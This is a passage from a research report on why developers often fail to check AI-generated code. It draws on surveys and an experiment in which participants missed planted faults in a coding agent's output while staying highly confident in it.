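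The explanation that checking takes too much **time and effort** has good support from what people report. Half of Wu's respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The statement included the reason, so people who approved such code for a different reason couldn't say so. But other answers also support the explanation: 59% of Wu's respondents found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, the highest figure for any of ten kinds of supervision, and 38% of Sonar's respondents found AI code harder to review than a colleague's.

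The volume of code is probably part of what makes checking hard. Besides the 69% who said line-by-line review can't keep up, 55% of Wu's respondents had difficulty with large changes or changes across many files. Use of agents has also grown quickly, from 31% of Stack Overflow's respondents in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. None of these surveys measured how much code each person receives, so they don't show whether the people with the most code check the smallest share of it.

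I haven't seen much evidence about deadlines. Wu's respondents who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't understand, but the correlation was only 0.21, and this pressure is not the same as a deadline. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they accepted output without much thought when rushing. Their accounts are plausible, but none of these studies compared the same people with and without a tight deadline.

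Evidence conflicts on how low stakes affect checking. Dissanayake's interviewees said that they check important work more carefully. Stack Overflow's respondents also seem to keep AI away from some of the riskiest jobs. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. These respondents' distrust affects which tasks they hand over, which a survey that asks only about checking would miss.

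But Wu's 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents. Both patterns could arise because some respondents tick more boxes than others, which the researchers can't completely rule out. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that people mostly skip checks where little can go wrong.

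Overconfidence is the only one of the five that researchers measured against known errors. After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each write six short Python functions with a coding agent. Every function had to pass automatic checks, which participants were told covered only basic functionality. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts, excluding one with no usable result. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they didn't fix it (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

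Participants were almost as confident in the faulty code as in code they had corrected. The researchers showed them their results after three tasks, but this made no clear difference to their confidence in the next three. Experience with agents didn't help either, but experience with Python did. Python beginners fixed 17% of the faults, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%.

One part of the experiment suggests that a single success may be enough to make people relax after a failure. In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct result came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop means little.

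The experiment is a limited guide to behavior at work because the researchers planted the faults, the tasks were short, and nothing depended on the result. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't deserve much effort. The share of faults that people fixed also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% mostly reflects these particular tasks. The high confidence is harder to explain by these limits, since people who knew they had made little effort had good reason to give a low rating.

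This also makes Sonar's 96% less puzzling, because a developer can believe that AI code is often wrong and still think each piece they look at is fine.

### Why the answers may overstate checking

Professionals know they are supposed to check AI output, and some will say they check more often than they do. Wu and colleagues made their survey anonymous to reduce this, and asked about the past month so that people had less to remember. A more basic problem is that respondents decide for themselves what counts as a check. Dissanayake's team recorded what participants actually did with the silent faults, which shows the range of behavior that people might call checking.

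| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, which brings the total to 28.)

In 92% of cases, the participant could have truthfully reported in a survey that they had checked the agent's work, but many of these checks had little chance of finding anything. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's approved charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Some participants in the experiment ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to "check" its code, which wouldn't necessarily reveal this fault. Testing a cancelled charge was more thoughtful, but the code would have passed that test too. Testing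 a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero.

In five cases the participant ran a test that exposed the fault, looked at the result and didn't see what it meant.

Asking people how thorough they are doesn't solve the problem. When participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual on a task, they had generally spent longer on it and run the code more often. But people who consistently rated themselves highly were not clearly more thorough than those who rated themselves low. This weakens surveys, because they compare different people, usually on one occasion.

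Surveys can also understate checking. A developer may not think of a company's automated tests as a check, even if they run on every change. The researchers who took part in O'Brien's study mentioned tests far less often in their own accounts than when they saw tests on a list. Chat records don't resolve the problem, because they miss whatever people do outside the chat. For most office work, nobody has compared what people report with what they do, so we don't know how much surveys overstate checking or, in some jobs, whether they overstate or understate it.

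Counting checks can also hide an improvement. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, perhaps because they had seen their earlier results or had some practice. Yet the share of cases in which they made an extra check barely changed, from 92% to 91%.
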